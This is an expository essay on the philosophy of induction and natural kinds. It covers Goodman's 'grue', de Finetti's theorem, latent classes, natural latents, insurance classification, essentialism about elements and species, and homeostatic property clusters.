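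We can see that a stone is green by looking at it, but to find out whether it is grue we also need to know when someone first examined it. This difference between the two vocabularies may well explain why no language has a word for grue. But it is a fact about human eyes and light, so anyone who uses it to explain why "green" is projectible and "grue" is not is no longer relying on logic alone.

In *Qualities, Universals, Kinds, and the New Riddle of Induction*, Burke asks how we can be sure that the sciences contain no subtler terms of the same sort as Goodman's invented "grue". People once had good evidence for counting whales as fish, but it was limited to the features they looked at, just as a date limits the evidence in Goodman's example. Medieval astronomers' evidence for celestial spheres was similarly limited to what they could see with the naked eye.

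In some cases, "grue" is the better term to project. Imagine a mint that prints green banknotes until the end of 2029 and blue ones from then on, and that inspects each note on the day it prints it. Every note so far is both green and grue, and anybody who knows the mint's plan will expect the first note of 2030 to be blue. *Goodman's Paradox* uses imaginary cases in which it is reasonable to project "grue" and not "green" to argue that the choice of term depends largely on background knowledge. We refuse to project "grue" for emeralds because we believe that how they get their colour has nothing to do with anybody inspecting them.

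### Entrenchment

Goodman's solution was to compare how often people had used each term to make predictions about new cases, which he called the term's entrenchment. People have used "green" this way many times, and nobody has seriously used "grue". When two generalisations fit the evidence equally well but conflict about new cases, he proposed dropping the one whose term is much less entrenched. Entrenchment belongs to the class of things a term applies to, so the French "vert" is as entrenched as "green".

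Goodman also explained how people can make predictions about things they have never made predictions about before. Suppose someone has emptied many bags of marbles from one stack and found that the colour differs from bag to bag but is always the same within a bag. She then takes one red marble from a new bag. That marble is good evidence that the rest of the bag is red, because the other bags support the more general claim that every bag in the stack is uniform in colour.

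Critics usually object that entrenchment is a fact about people, and the colour of the next emerald doesn't depend on what people have habitually predicted. In 1860, people had been making predictions about "jade" for centuries. "Jadeite", which the French mineralogist Alexis Damour coined in 1863, had no such history, yet it was the better term to project. Goodman's rule would have let people abandon a generalisation about jade once they found counterexamples, but it gives no reason to expect that predictions using entrenched terms will keep being correct until then.

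Goodman could reply that he never promised to justify induction. As Burke recounts, he thought the demand for a justification was misplaced, since nobody can justify deduction without using deduction either. He wanted rules that separate the inductions we accept from those we reject. It is disputed whether entrenchment provides even that, and *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, a 1965 critique, uses counterexamples to argue that it does not. On a related point, the philosopher Ian Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds: Rosy Dawn, Scholastic Twilight*, agrees with Goodman that there is no class of natural kinds, only "relevant kinds", which are habitual, traditional or devised for some new purpose.

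A term's record of success is at best evidence that the things it picks out are alike, so entrenchment cannot replace the common ground that premise 3 requires.

### Quine's sense of similarity

Quine traced the difference between "green" and "grue" to the sense of similarity that humans, like other animals, are born with. By this standard, two green emeralds are more alike than a green one and a blue one, so green things form a kind and grue things do not. Quine used natural selection to explain why this sense of similarity suits the world. Creatures whose sense of similarity led them to bad predictions tended to die before they could reproduce.

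In a passage that *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces, Quine describes how a person's standards of similarity change and multiply as she grows up, until she acquires standards that depend on scientific hypotheses rather than on how things strike her. By those scientific standards, whales belong with cows. Colour dominates our inborn sense of similarity, presumably because it helped our ancestors find food, but Quine thought colours would not qualify as kinds in a scientific account of the universe. This agrees with what Mill said about white things.

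However, natural selection alone cannot favour "green" over "grue". Until 2030, a creature that innately grouped things by whether they are grue would eat the same berries, avoid the same snakes and leave as many offspring as one that grouped them by whether they are green. It is sensible to object that no known biological mechanism could produce such a creature, or that a berry's colour has nothing to do with the calendar, but both objections themselves project past experience into the future. Quine accepted this circularity because he believed there is no standpoint outside science from which to judge science. Only people who already trust some of their inductions can therefore use his explanation.

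The later part of Quine's account is more useful to a working scientist. A chemist expects two samples to behave alike because of a theory about atoms, and once she has that theory she hardly needs a general notion of similarity. Quine saw the ability to do without such a notion as a sign of a mature science.

### Keynes and Broad on nature's variety

Some decades before Goodman, the British philosopher C. D. Broad asked what nature would have to be like for induction to work at all. In two papers of 1918 and 1920 he compared the study of crows to drawing balls from a bag. Suppose the bag holds n balls, and before any draws every possible number of black ones, from none to n, is equally likely. Someone takes out m balls and all are black. The probability that the next one is black is then

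(m + 1) / (m + 2),

but the probability that all n are black is only

(m + 1) / (n + 1).

If there are a million crows and the thousand observed so far are all black, the probability that the next crow is black is about 0.999, while the probability that all million are black is about 0.001. These figures assume that the crows were sampled at random, like balls drawn from an urn, but nobody can sample crows that died long ago or have not yet hatched.

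Yet people are much more confident than this in many laws. Broad concluded that they must be relying on a further assumption about nature, and he found part of it in natural kinds. Actual things cluster around a few of the possible combinations of properties, and most of the other combinations are empty. A naturalist who believes that crows form one of these clusters can treat each crow as further evidence of where the cluster lies, which someone drawing from an arbitrary bag cannot do.

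John Maynard Keynes, better known as an economist, put a similar thought into his *Treatise on Probability* (1921). His concern was with a law's probability before the evidence comes in. Say that a law starts with probability p, and that each instance would have had a probability q of agreeing with it even if the law were false, independently of the others. After n favourable instances the law's probability is

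p / (p + (1 − p)qⁿ).

With p at 0.001 and q at 0.5, ten instances raise the probability to about a half and twenty raise it to 0.999. But if p is zero, the probability stays at zero however many instances there are. Keynes feared that p would have to be zero if things had infinitely many independent properties, since there would then be no reason to expect any two of them to occur together.

Keynes therefore supposed that the properties we observe all arise from a limited number of "generator" properties. If ten generators produced all the observable properties of minerals, there would be only 2^10, or 1,024, combinations of them. Suppose that a stone's density and hardness come from some of these generators. There is then a chance above zero that its melting point comes from the same ones, in which case any stone with that density and hardness will also have that melting point. The law connecting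 these properties starts with a probability above zero, which instances can raise. Keynes called his supposition the principle of limited independent variety. He argued that the principle needed only some initial probability, and he didn't claim to know that it was true.

Keynes recognised that it would be a problem if different generators could produce the same observable property. Jade is an actual case, since its two minerals are tough and often green for different reasons. "Jade" fails to project even though the number of minerals on earth is limited, as Keynes's principle requires. Limited variety also does not by itself lower the starting probability of "All emeralds are grue". A chemist needs to know whether the samples in front of her have the same generators, and she cannot learn that from a principle about nature as a whole.

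### Induction without a doctrine of kinds

The American pragmatist John Dewey thought it was a mistake to start from kinds. According to the encyclopedia article *Natural kind*, he saw nature as a collection of reliable processes that competent inquiry can discover, rather than a collection of natural kinds. In his view, people who assume that kinds are given mistake a relation between concepts for evidence about existing things. He called an inference "a more or less wild guess" unless it was grounded in the evidence its own material provides.

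Burke applies Dewey's logic to Goodman's puzzle. Modern logic writes every predicate the same way, but Dewey distinguished uses that this notation doesn't separate. A thermometer reading is used to describe a quality of a particular thing. Temperature in the theory of ideal gases is an abstract idea, which physicists relate to other ideas by definition. "Water in a fluid state" names a kind, and applying it requires both a procedure, the proper use of a thermometer, and a range of results, normally between 0 and 100 degrees centigrade. Anyone can define "grue" as an abstract idea, but on Burke's account the definition doesn't yet make it suitable for induction. Another defect, on his account, is that the definition builds a limit on observation into the term itself. An astronomer would do something similar by defining "planet" so that only observations made with today's instruments could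 ever count.

Burke's diagnosis helps less with the banknotes, where the date in the definition is exactly what makes the prediction correct. Dewey's general warning is sound, and it is a good objection to anyone who hopes to use a list of kinds to determine which inductions will succeed, but it is not an objection to premise 3. Bottles from one mould are alike because of the mould, so a glassmaker who finds a flaw in the first dozen has reason to expect it in the next. The mould is one of Dewey's reliable processes, and it is also something the bottles have in common that makes them alike in further respects.

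John Norton, a philosopher of science, gave the opposition its most developed form in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003). He compares two inferences: some samples of bismuth melt at 271 degrees centigrade, therefore all do; and some samples of wax melt at 91 degrees, therefore all do. They have the same form, but only the first is good, because samples of a chemical element generally agree in their physical properties, whereas "wax" names many different mixtures. Norton concludes that there are no universal rules of induction. In his view, facts about the elements warrant the inductions about bismuth, other facts warrant other inductions, and nobody needs a principle about the whole of nature such as Keynes's.

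In later work Norton discusses Marie Curie, who had only minute amounts of radium chloride yet stated what form its crystals take in general. That was enough because crystallographers had already established that a substance generally has one characteristic crystal form, though some, such as phosphorus, have several. This reasoning is a good answer to Mill's question about the chemist and the crows. One specimen is enough when there is independent reason to think that specimens agree in the property concerned, and there is much less reason to think so for the colour of birds.

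One difficulty for Norton is that chemists learned by induction that samples of an element are alike, and this induction must have relied on further facts, which somebody also had to learn. He accepts this, but holds that the inductions of a science support one another without resting on any universal rule. His theory explains well why the inference about bismuth is better than the one about wax. Like Quine's, it does less to answer someone who doubts every induction at once.

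Koslicki (2008), in *Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms*, argues that the role kinds play in inductive arguments, laws of nature and causal explanations helps justify believing that they exist. If Norton is right, that role depends on many separate facts, and it would be rash to infer from them that the world as a whole divides into kinds.

But one of these separate facts, that samples of an element generally agree in their physical properties, is a claim about a shared nature, at least in the weak sense that being the same element makes the samples alike in ways nobody has yet checked. "Wax" fails because its samples have no such shared nature. The mint's plan plays the same role for the banknotes, as does whatever filled each of Goodman's bags with marbles of one colour. Norton's objection succeeds against Mill and Keynes, who wanted one account to cover all inductions. Premise 3, though,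 requires only that there be some common ground in each case, which the science concerned can then identify.

Opinion polls are a harder case for Premise 3, and they show that it is too strong as it stands and needs an exception for random samples. A pollster who telephones a thousand voters at random from a list can estimate how many of the others support a new tax, although voters are as mixed a collection as white things and nothing need make their opinions alike. The local fact that warrants her estimate is that each voter on the list had the same chance of a call, which is all that the voters need to have in common. The exception is narrow, because the sample supports an estimate only for the voters on the list at the time of the poll. A chemist cannot draw at random from all the phosphorus that anyone will ever heat, so she still needs a reason to think that samples outside the range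 she drew from are like the ones she has tested.

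## Common probability: how one case can be evidence about another

In a random poll, one person's answer is evidence about another's even when the two people have very little in common. Probability theory can show more generally how little the members of a category must share for a finding about one to be evidence about another.

### One unknown rate or many

Suppose a gardener has some old seeds. Seeds that stayed dry germinate at a rate of 0.9 and seeds that got damp at a rate of 0.1, and she thinks dry and damp equally likely. If r is a seed's rate and P stands for probability, then before she sows anything

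P(first seed germinates) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

If the seeds spent the winter together on one shelf, they all have the same r, and she just doesn't know which. Now the first seed comes up. Dry seeds do this nine times as often as damp ones, so the probability that r is 0.9 rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the chance that the second seed germinates becomes

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If the second seed comes up too, the chance for the third is about 0.89.

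Suppose instead that the previous owner kept each seed in its own envelope and tossed a fair coin for each envelope to choose between a dry cupboard and a damp one. When the first seed comes up, the gardener can conclude that it was probably in the dry cupboard. But the toss for the first envelope did not affect the toss for the second, so the second seed's chance is still 0.5, and the next seed's chance would still be 0.5 after a thousand successes.

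She would accept the same bets on any single seed under either arrangement, and the seeds look equally alike in both. The arrangements differ only in whether one unknown fact underlies all the outcomes, as premise 3 would lead us to expect.

The gardener may not know whether the seeds shared a shelf or were kept in separate envelopes. If she gives each arrangement an even chance, one success raises her probability of success for the next seed to 0.66. Ten successes in a row would have a probability of about 0.17 with a single shelf and 0.001 with separate envelopes, so after ten she can be more than 99% sure that the seeds shared a shelf. She can therefore start to generalise before she has established a common ground, as long as she gives one some chance beforehand, much as Keynes required of a law. This suggests a small correction to premise 3. A real chance of a common ground can make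 an inference reasonable, but such inferences will keep succeeding only if the common ground exists.

### De Finetti's theorem

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician and actuary, asked what follows if someone considers the order of the cases irrelevant, instead of assuming an unknown rate. A sequence is exchangeable for a person if she gives the same probability to every ordering of the same results. With the seeds from one shelf, for example, each ordering of two successes and a failure has a probability of 0.045.

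According to de Finetti's theorem, anyone who regards an endless sequence as exchangeable has exactly the expectations of someone who believes that one fixed but unknown rate governs every case, and that the outcomes are otherwise independent. *De Finetti's Theorem in Categorical Probability* (2021) compares this to repeatedly flipping a coin whose bias nobody knows. In symbols, the probability of a particular sequence with k successes in n cases is the average of

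rᵏ(1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

over all possible rates r, weighted by how probable the person thinks each one is.

The theorem also shows how strongly one case bears on the next. Let m be the average of the possible rates and v their variance, which measures how widely they spread around m. Then

P(second succeeds, given that the first did) = m + v/m.

For the seeds on one shelf, m is 0.5 and v is 0.16, which gives 0.82 again. The seeds in separate envelopes are also exchangeable, but for the gardener they all have the same known chance of 0.5, so v is zero and she learns nothing from one about another. Exchangeability is therefore not enough to make one case evidence about another, because the common rate must also be uncertain.

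A common unknown rate is the least that cases could share and still count as having a shared nature. It requires only that evidence about the rate from the examined cases also applies to the others. An essence would determine what every member is like, and a common cause would give an investigator something to look for, but a common rate does neither. Members that share a rate of 0.5, for example, will differ from one another half the time.

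Even the rate may not be a real feature of the cases. *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) explains that de Finetti took probabilities to be a person's judgements and thought we only reason "as if" there were an unknown probability in the world. The same paper mentions Pólya's urn, which illustrates the point. Put one black and one white ball in an urn, draw a ball, and return it with another of the same colour. If the first m draws are all black, the probability that the next is black is (m + 1)/(m + 2), just as it was for Broad's bag of balls. An observer who sees only the colours cannot distinguish the urn from a coin whose bias could equally well have been anything between zero and one. Yet the urn has no fixed bias at the start. Each draw changes the odds for the next, and the draws have this process in common.

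*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) credits de Finetti with solving Hume's problem of why the future should resemble the past. That seems too generous, because a person has to judge the cases exchangeable before his theorem applies. Someone who judged emeralds exchangeable with respect to "grue" instead of "green" could use the same mathematics to predict blue ones. According to *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016), de Finetti treated exchangeability as an inductive assumption that people combine with rules for learning from observation, and he did not think rationality requires it. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) makes the more modest claim that the theorem reveals the assumption on which an apparently objective conclusion rests.

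The exact theorem also requires a sequence that could go on forever. If exactly one of two raffle tickets wins, their order is irrelevant, but a win for the first rules out a win for the second. For long finite sequences, the theorem holds approximately, with a calculable error.

De Finetti also considered cases that are only analogous, such as seeds of two different species. The gardener may think that a seed's species matters but that order within a species does not, a condition he called partial exchangeability. Suppose each species has a rate of 0.9 or 0.1, and she thinks it 75% likely that the two rates are the same. One success then raises the chance for the next seed of that species to 0.82 and for a seed of the other to 0.66. A finding about jadeite could likewise be evidence about nephrite to some degree, and that degree could differ from property to property.

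### Hidden classes

A chemist who recognises phosphorus by a few tests and predicts that it will burn is reasoning from some properties of a sample to another property of the same sample. Statisticians describe this kind of inference with the latent class model, in which each case belongs to a class that nobody observes directly. If x₁, x₂, …, xₙ are the observed properties of a case, k stands for a class, and πₖ is the share of all cases that belong to class k, then

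P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = Σₖ πₖ × P(x₁ | k) × P(x₂ | k) × … × P(xₙ | k).

The vertical bar means "given", and Σₖ means adding up the results for all the classes. *An integration of decision trees into latent class modeling with covariates* (2026) explains that, in this formula, the overall pattern is a mixture of the patterns in the classes, weighted by class size, and that the properties are independent of one another within a class.

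A standard textbook example concerns 1,000 people and two journals, A and B. Of the 500 who read A, 52% also read B, compared with 28% of the 500 who don't read A. The link disappears among people with the same level of education.

| | Share of A's readers who read B | Share of the others who read B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 52% | 28% |
| More educated | 60% | 60% |
| Less educated | 20% | 20% |

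Among people with the same level of education, reading A makes no difference to whether someone reads B. But 80% of A's readers have more education, so if we know only that a person reads A, the probability that they read B is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52. One property predicts the other because it is evidence about the class. If nobody had recorded education, a researcher with answers to enough other questions about people's reading could look for hidden classes within which the answers are unrelated.

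Finding such classes is weaker evidence that a kind exists than it may seem. A model that puts every combination of properties in its own class fits any data, so the result is interesting only if a few classes are enough. Independence within a class is also an idealisation, and *Beyond Local Independence* (2026) points out that real data often violate it. For instance, answers to two questions with nearly the same wording will be correlated even among people of the same class.

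### Thingspace

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, popularized a similar idea in *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*, which treats every object as a point in a space with one dimension for each characteristic. A robin has one coordinate for its mass, another for its volume, and millions more for its DNA. Robins lie close together, sparrows and pigeons lie nearby, and penguins form an outlying group. On this view, a category like "bird" corresponds to a cluster, which need not have an essence.

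Only some boundaries in such a space make useful categories. *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, another essay in Yudkowsky's series, describes days by sky, temperature, humidity and wind, which gives 24 possible days but 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, ways of dividing them into two groups. Most of these divisions are just lists of days, like the arbitrary sets in the ugly duckling theorem. Yudkowsky recommends drawing simple boundaries around regions where the points are unusually dense. His invented word "wiggin", for a person with black hair and green eyes, has a simple boundary, but unless there is some further reason to pick out these people, the word doesn't help anyone predict anything about them.

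Thingspace has the same difficulty with axes and scales as Gärdenfors's spaces. Readers of the essays replied that it has no fixed axes and that the metaphor really stands for conditional independence, a link Yudkowsky had made himself in *Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes* (2008). In his example, speaking a language, having ten fingers, wearing clothes, having red blood and being vulnerable to hemlock are all evidence for one another. But once we know that Fred is human, these properties are no longer evidence about each other, so learning that he lost a finger in an accident tells us nothing about whether he wears clothes. Yudkowsky adds that this usually isn't quite true, though assuming it makes the calculations much easier.

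This reply removes part of the difficulty. A change of units can regroup the points, as it did with the pieces of jade, but two properties that are independent within a class remain so in any units. The reply still doesn't settle which properties to measure. *Natural Latents The Concepts* suggests looking for clusters that appear with many different choices of axes. Dogs, for example, form a cluster by genome, and also by face, fur and bark. The choice matters much less for such clusters, though a scientist still has to try several choices to find them.

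### Natural latents

Two people can make the same predictions using different hidden variables, so one person's categories might not correspond to anything in the other's. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for conditions that guarantee translation between them. A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity in a model that nobody observes directly, like the hidden class discussed earlier. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural with respect to two or more parts of the world if it meets two conditions.

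- Mediation: once we know the latent, the parts are independent of one another.
- Redundancy: we can work out the latent from any one of the parts alone.

Temperature meets both conditions, at least approximately, for a gas that has reached equilibrium in a closed container. A thermometer in one corner gives nearly the same reading as one in another, so you can measure the temperature from any sizeable part of the gas. Given the temperature, the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in one part provide no further information about those in a distant part.

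Suppose Alice and Bob have models of the same two parts, X₁ and X₂, with Alice using the latent A and Bob using B. If A is natural and B satisfies mediation, the theorem implies that B determines A, so anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could calculate Alice's.

1. Because B satisfies mediation, whatever X₁ and X₂ reveal about each other is already contained in B.
2. Because A satisfies redundancy, X₁ alone reveals A, and so does X₂ alone.
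3. The value of A is therefore something that X₁ and X₂ reveal about each other, so it must be contained in B.

Alice can get this guarantee only if her latent A meets the redundancy condition, which requires that X₁ alone determine A and that X₂ alone do so too. Bob is free to use X₁ itself as his latent, since once he knows X₁ he can learn nothing more about it from X₂. His latent then determines hers only if X₁ alone determines A. The same argument applies to X₂.

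The guarantee holds in only one direction, because Bob's latent may contain a great deal that Alice's leaves out. If both latents are natural, each determines the other. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same two parts, make the same predictions about those parts, and each use a latent that accounts for everything the parts reveal about each other. Wentworth and Lorell hope to apply the result to people from different cultures, to humans and AI systems, and to old and new scientific theories. For theories, the assumption of shared predictions is hard to meet, and the theorem applies to an old concept only where the new theory keeps the old predictions. A carver who expected all jade to have one density and a chemist who knew about the two minerals made different predictions, so the theorem gave neither of them a guarantee about the other's category.

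Exact natural latents are rare, so it matters that the result tolerates small errors. Wentworth and Lorell measure these errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch almost always reveals which side was more frequent in the first. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits, most of it from coins that are nearly fair. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the more frequent side in the first batch.

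Redundancy is a stronger condition than de Finetti's common rate. According to *Natural Latents The Concepts*, three flips of a biased coin have no natural latent, because one flip is evidence about the next but cannot reveal the bias. Two batches of 500 flips do have one, because each batch is large enough to reveal the bias. Similarly, a single dog may have three legs, so the parts have to be large random sets of dogs, each of which shows what dogs are generally like. One natural latent, being a dog, links the many properties of a single animal, as in the latent class model. Another, the general statistics of dogs, links one set of dogs to another, as the common rate linked the seeds.

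A reader of that essay objected that no single atom of a dog reveals that it belongs to a dog, although "dog" surely summarises something about how the atoms are arranged. One of the theory's developers agreed that full redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday abstractions, and said that work on finding a better one was under way. Whether a quantity is natural also depends on which parts are being compared. If two cylinders of gas push against each other through joined pistons of equal size, they settle at the same pressure but may keep different temperatures. Pressure is therefore natural across the two cylinders, while temperature is natural only within each.

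### Generalising over a mixture

Insurers generalise over classes whose members they know to be unlike. IRMI's *The Evolution of Commercial Insurance Pricing*, from an insurance trade publisher, explains that the basic charge for a customer is the average loss of everyone in the class, even where their risks differ considerably. A seminar handout from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2012) says that estimating the average for a class is a different task from predicting what will happen to one member, and that the second is both impossible and unnecessary. If insurers can run a business on averages over a mixed class, premise 3 looks mistaken.

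Consider a class with two hidden subgroups, whose members succeed at rates of 90% and 10%. If w is the share of the first subgroup, the success rate of the whole class is

0.9w + 0.1(1 − w).

In a sample with 80% from the first subgroup, the rate is 0.72 + 0.02 = 74%. In a population with 20% from the first, it is 0.18 + 0.08 = 26%. Someone who projected the sample's result onto this population would overestimate the rate by 48 percentage points, and a sample of a million would not help, because it would only measure the 74% more precisely.

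The projection works for new cases that come from the same mixture as the sample. They are then exchangeable with the old ones, so by de Finetti's theorem they can be treated as having a common rate, though no individual succeeds at a rate of 74%. The cases share the make-up of the population and the way they are drawn from it. If the investigator already knows the mixture, one member's success is evidence about that member, whose chance of succeeding again rises from 0.74 to 0.88, but not about any other member. Insurers rate some commercial customers individually for similar reasons.

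Some philosophers base all induction on sampling. Campbell and Franklin, in *Randomness and the Justification of Induction*, defend an argument that Donald Williams put forward in 1947 and David Stove later improved. It relies on the mathematical fact that most large samples closely match the population they come from, however mixed it is. Of all possible samples of 1,000 from a large population with a success rate of 26%, more than 99% have a rate within four percentage points of that. A sample at 74% would be extremely unlikely in a random draw, but it would be expected if members of the first subgroup were easier to reach. We can't tell from the mathematics which of these happened. Peirce, in *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903), considered induction from a random selection far more certain than any other kind, but he confined it to finite collections that one can sample so that every member would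 turn up equally often in the long run, which rules out next year's customers.

*Inductive Reasoning Involving Social Kinds* raises the same difficulty about public policy. Arguments for racial profiling and for affirmative action both begin by projecting past statistics about a group into the future. The paper argues that this step is hard to justify, though it looks trivial beside the moral one.

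In insurance, the price can change the mixture of customers in a class. Suppose half the customers cost an insurer $900 a year on average and the other half $100, and the insurer charges everyone $500. The cheaper customers have a reason to leave, and if half of them do, the average cost of those who remain rises to about $633. The insurer now loses money at the old price, but raising it drives away more of the cheaper customers. According to an American actuarial standard quoted in The Actuary's *The Old and the Beautiful*, this is likely when expected outcomes vary too much within a class.

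Premise 3 survives the objection if the "something common" can be a stable mixture, which is a property of the population rather than of any member. The average of a mixed class applies to new cases only while the mixture stays the same. If all members succeed at the same rate, however, half of them can be removed without changing the average, as long as the removal doesn't depend on the outcome. This is one reason medical researchers test for hidden subgroups. Someone who has identified the subgroups and measured each one's rate can also predict the 26% for the second population, because the separate rates carry over even though the average doesn't.

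Finer classes, however, have less reliable statistics. The American Academy of Actuaries describes a balance between homogeneity (how alike the members of a class are) and credibility (how reliable its statistics are). If an insurer divides 10,000 drivers into 1,000 classes, each class has only ten drivers, and one bad accident will distort that class's average. The Academy concludes that no single classification of a set of risks is statistically correct, and that the right balance depends partly on what the insurance is for.

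## Shared nature: essences, property clusters, causes and descent

A chemist predicting how the next sample of gold will behave, or a doctor predicting how the next patient will fare, needs each member of a category to resemble the others. An insurer needs only a stable average, even if the members differ widely. Philosophers disagree about what could make the members of a category alike. They might share a hidden essence, a set of properties that some process keeps together, a place in a network of causes, or an ancestor. The differences between these proposals are clearest when each is applied to the chemical elements, biological species, and multiple sclerosis, a disease of the brain and spinal cord.

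### Hidden essences

A property is essential to a thing if the thing could not be what it is without that property, and accidental otherwise. Slater and Borghini, in *Lessons from the Scientific Butchery*, illustrate the distinction with Roger Federer. He could have chosen another career and still been the same person, so playing tennis is accidental to him, but it is much less clear that he could have lacked rationality. Essentialists about kinds say that gold's colour is accidental and its atomic number, 79, is essential.

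Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam gave this view its modern form in the 1970s, mostly through thought experiments. Kripke argued that if the yellow of gold turned out to be an optical illusion, we would conclude that gold isn't yellow, not that there is no gold. So a thing need not be yellow to be gold. Looking like gold isn't enough either, because a metal with the same appearance but a different atomic number would be something else. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the lakes contain a liquid that is colourless, tasteless and good to drink but is made of a compound other than H₂O. He held that this liquid would not be water.

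Most of these arguments show only that some hidden property is necessary for membership, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Kripke argued, for example, that animals that looked like tigers but turned out to be reptiles would not be tigers. If so, being a mammal is necessary for being a tiger, but it is not sufficient. The philosopher Nathan Salmon also showed that getting from "this glass of water contains H₂O" to "all water must be H₂O" requires assuming that being the same substance consists in having the same chemical structure. That assumption is already essentialist, so the argument can't establish essentialism without presupposing some of it.

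The assumption may still be true, and it would explain why the properties of a kind occur together. Every sample of gold would have the same structure, and that structure would produce gold's melting point, density and resistance to acids. A chemist who discovered a further effect of the structure in one sample could then expect it in the rest. Brian Ellis, an Australian philosopher, went further and held that the laws of nature follow from the essences of kinds, so the laws could not have been different. To predict how gold will behave, we need only assume that its structure has the same effects in every actual sample, even if the laws could have been different.

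### Atomic number and atomic weight

In the nineteenth century, the obvious candidate for the essence of an element was its atomic weight. Chemists could measure it, most of them believed that all atoms of an element had the same weight, and Dmitri Mendeleev used it to arrange his periodic table of 1869. But tellurium has a higher atomic weight than iodine, even though its chemical behaviour puts it one place earlier in the table. Mendeleev suspected that tellurium's measured weight was wrong.

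Research on radioactivity made the problem much worse. By 1913 chemists knew of substances that differed in atomic weight and radioactivity but that no chemical procedure could separate. The British chemist Frederick Soddy named them isotopes. Lead from uranium ores can have an atomic weight close to 206 and lead from thorium ores one close to 208, while ordinary lead has 207.2. Also in 1913, the English physicist Henry Moseley began to measure the X-rays that different elements emit, and found that their frequency rises in regular steps from one element to the next. The steps follow the electric charge of the nucleus, which equals its number of protons, or atomic number. Tellurium has 52 protons and iodine 53, so ordering them by atomic number agrees with their chemistry.

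Chemists could now define an element by atomic weight or by atomic number, and the two definitions grouped atoms differently. If atomic weight defined an element, lead would be several elements that behave alike in practically every chemical test. Some atoms of argon, potassium and calcium would belong together because they have almost exactly the same mass, although argon is an inert gas and potassium is a metal that catches fire in water. Atomic number gives chemists much better groups because it fixes how many electrons a neutral atom has, and the electrons largely determine how the atom bonds with others. By the early 1920s chemists had adopted atomic number as the criterion.

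Philosophers dispute whether chemists discovered the essence of the elements or decided what "element" should mean. LaPorte, in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, argues that it is a mistake to think scientists discover the essences of kinds through empirical research. Isotopes give his view some support. Radioactive decay depends on the neutrons in a nucleus as well as the protons, so a measurement of how fast carbon-14 decays does not carry over to carbon-12, which is stable. Heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms have an extra neutron, freezes at nearly 4°C rather than 0°C. A physicist who cared mainly about decay could reasonably have kept the word "element" for what we call an isotope. But chemical behaviour follows nuclear charge much more closely than weight, regardless of how anyone defines "element", so chemists had little choice once they wanted a category that would let them apply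 chemical findings from one sample to another.

### Robins, rhinos and patients

Species were the favourite example of natural kinds before chemical elements replaced them, and there is some case for counting them as natural kinds. The biologist Ernst Mayr, whom Slater and Borghini quote, was struck that people in the mountains of New Guinea recognised exactly the same species as a Western scientist did. If species are so distinct, it might seem that something inside every robin makes it a robin.

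Biologists have found no such essence for species, and John Dupré used facts of this sort against Kripke and Putnam in 1981. No sequence of genes belongs to all members of the fruit fly species *Drosophila melanogaster* and to nothing else. Even if somebody found one, a fly could lose it through mutation, and biologists would still place that fly in its parents' species. An exact internal match would not be sufficient either. If an animal just like a cat evolved independently on a distant planet, most biologists would deny that it was a cat. Species also turn into other species by small steps, whereas chemical elements have no intermediate stages between them.

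Michael Devitt is one of the few philosophers who still defend internal essences for species. He argues that something has to explain why Indian rhinos have one horn and African rhinos have two, and he takes it to be an underlying property of each group, probably a genetic one. "Indeed, what else could it be?" he asks, in a passage that Slater (2015) quotes in *Natural Kindness*. Devitt is right to ask for an explanation, but it need not be an essence. Indian rhinos have common ancestors, breed with one another and grow up in similar surroundings, and together these facts can keep the number of horns constant without any single property that all Indian rhinos have and all other animals lack.

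Multiple sclerosis does not fit essentialism well either. In this disease, the immune system damages myelin, the fatty sheath that insulates nerve fibres. Almost everyone with the disease has been infected with the Epstein-Barr virus, but so have about 95% of adults, so infection is far from sufficient for the disease. Damage to myelin isn't sufficient either, because it occurs in other diseases. Neurologists diagnose multiple sclerosis from symptoms and scans, and by ruling out alternatives.

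### Homeostatic property clusters

From the late 1980s, the American philosopher Richard Boyd developed an account that allows the members of a natural kind to differ. A property cluster is a set of properties that tend to occur together, although a member may lack any one of them. For Boyd, a natural kind is a property cluster plus whatever keeps its properties together. Some of the properties may make the others more likely, an underlying process may maintain them, or both. He called such a process a homeostatic mechanism, after the way a body keeps its temperature steady, but he used "mechanism" loosely enough to include common ancestry and a common environment.

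A property cluster can be reliable and still have exceptions, as human height shows. Hardly anyone is taller than 2.5 metres. A pituitary disorder can make a person grow that tall, but it often causes serious illness and early death, so very tall people seldom pass on whatever made them tall. A man of 2.6 metres is still human, and a tailor can still assume that the next customer will be shorter. Some clusters allow much less variation. The beard worm *Riftia pachyptila*, which lives at hot vents on the ocean floor, has no gut because bacteria inside it make its food. A worm without the traits these bacteria need would die, so a biologist can be confident of finding those traits in worms she has not yet examined.

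De Canson, in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, applies the account to multiple sclerosis. Immune cells called T cells bind to myelin, damage it and recruit other immune cells. The loss of myelin leaves scars, or plaques, and impairs nerve signals. This process explains why the features of the disease occur together. Plaques on the optic nerve reduce vision, and plaques elsewhere can disturb the bladder or the heart. The plaques also appear on brain scans. Drugs that dampen the immune system help many patients, and disability tends to grow as the damage accumulates. The process also explains why symptoms vary with where the plaques form, a variation that an essentialist would have to treat as noise.

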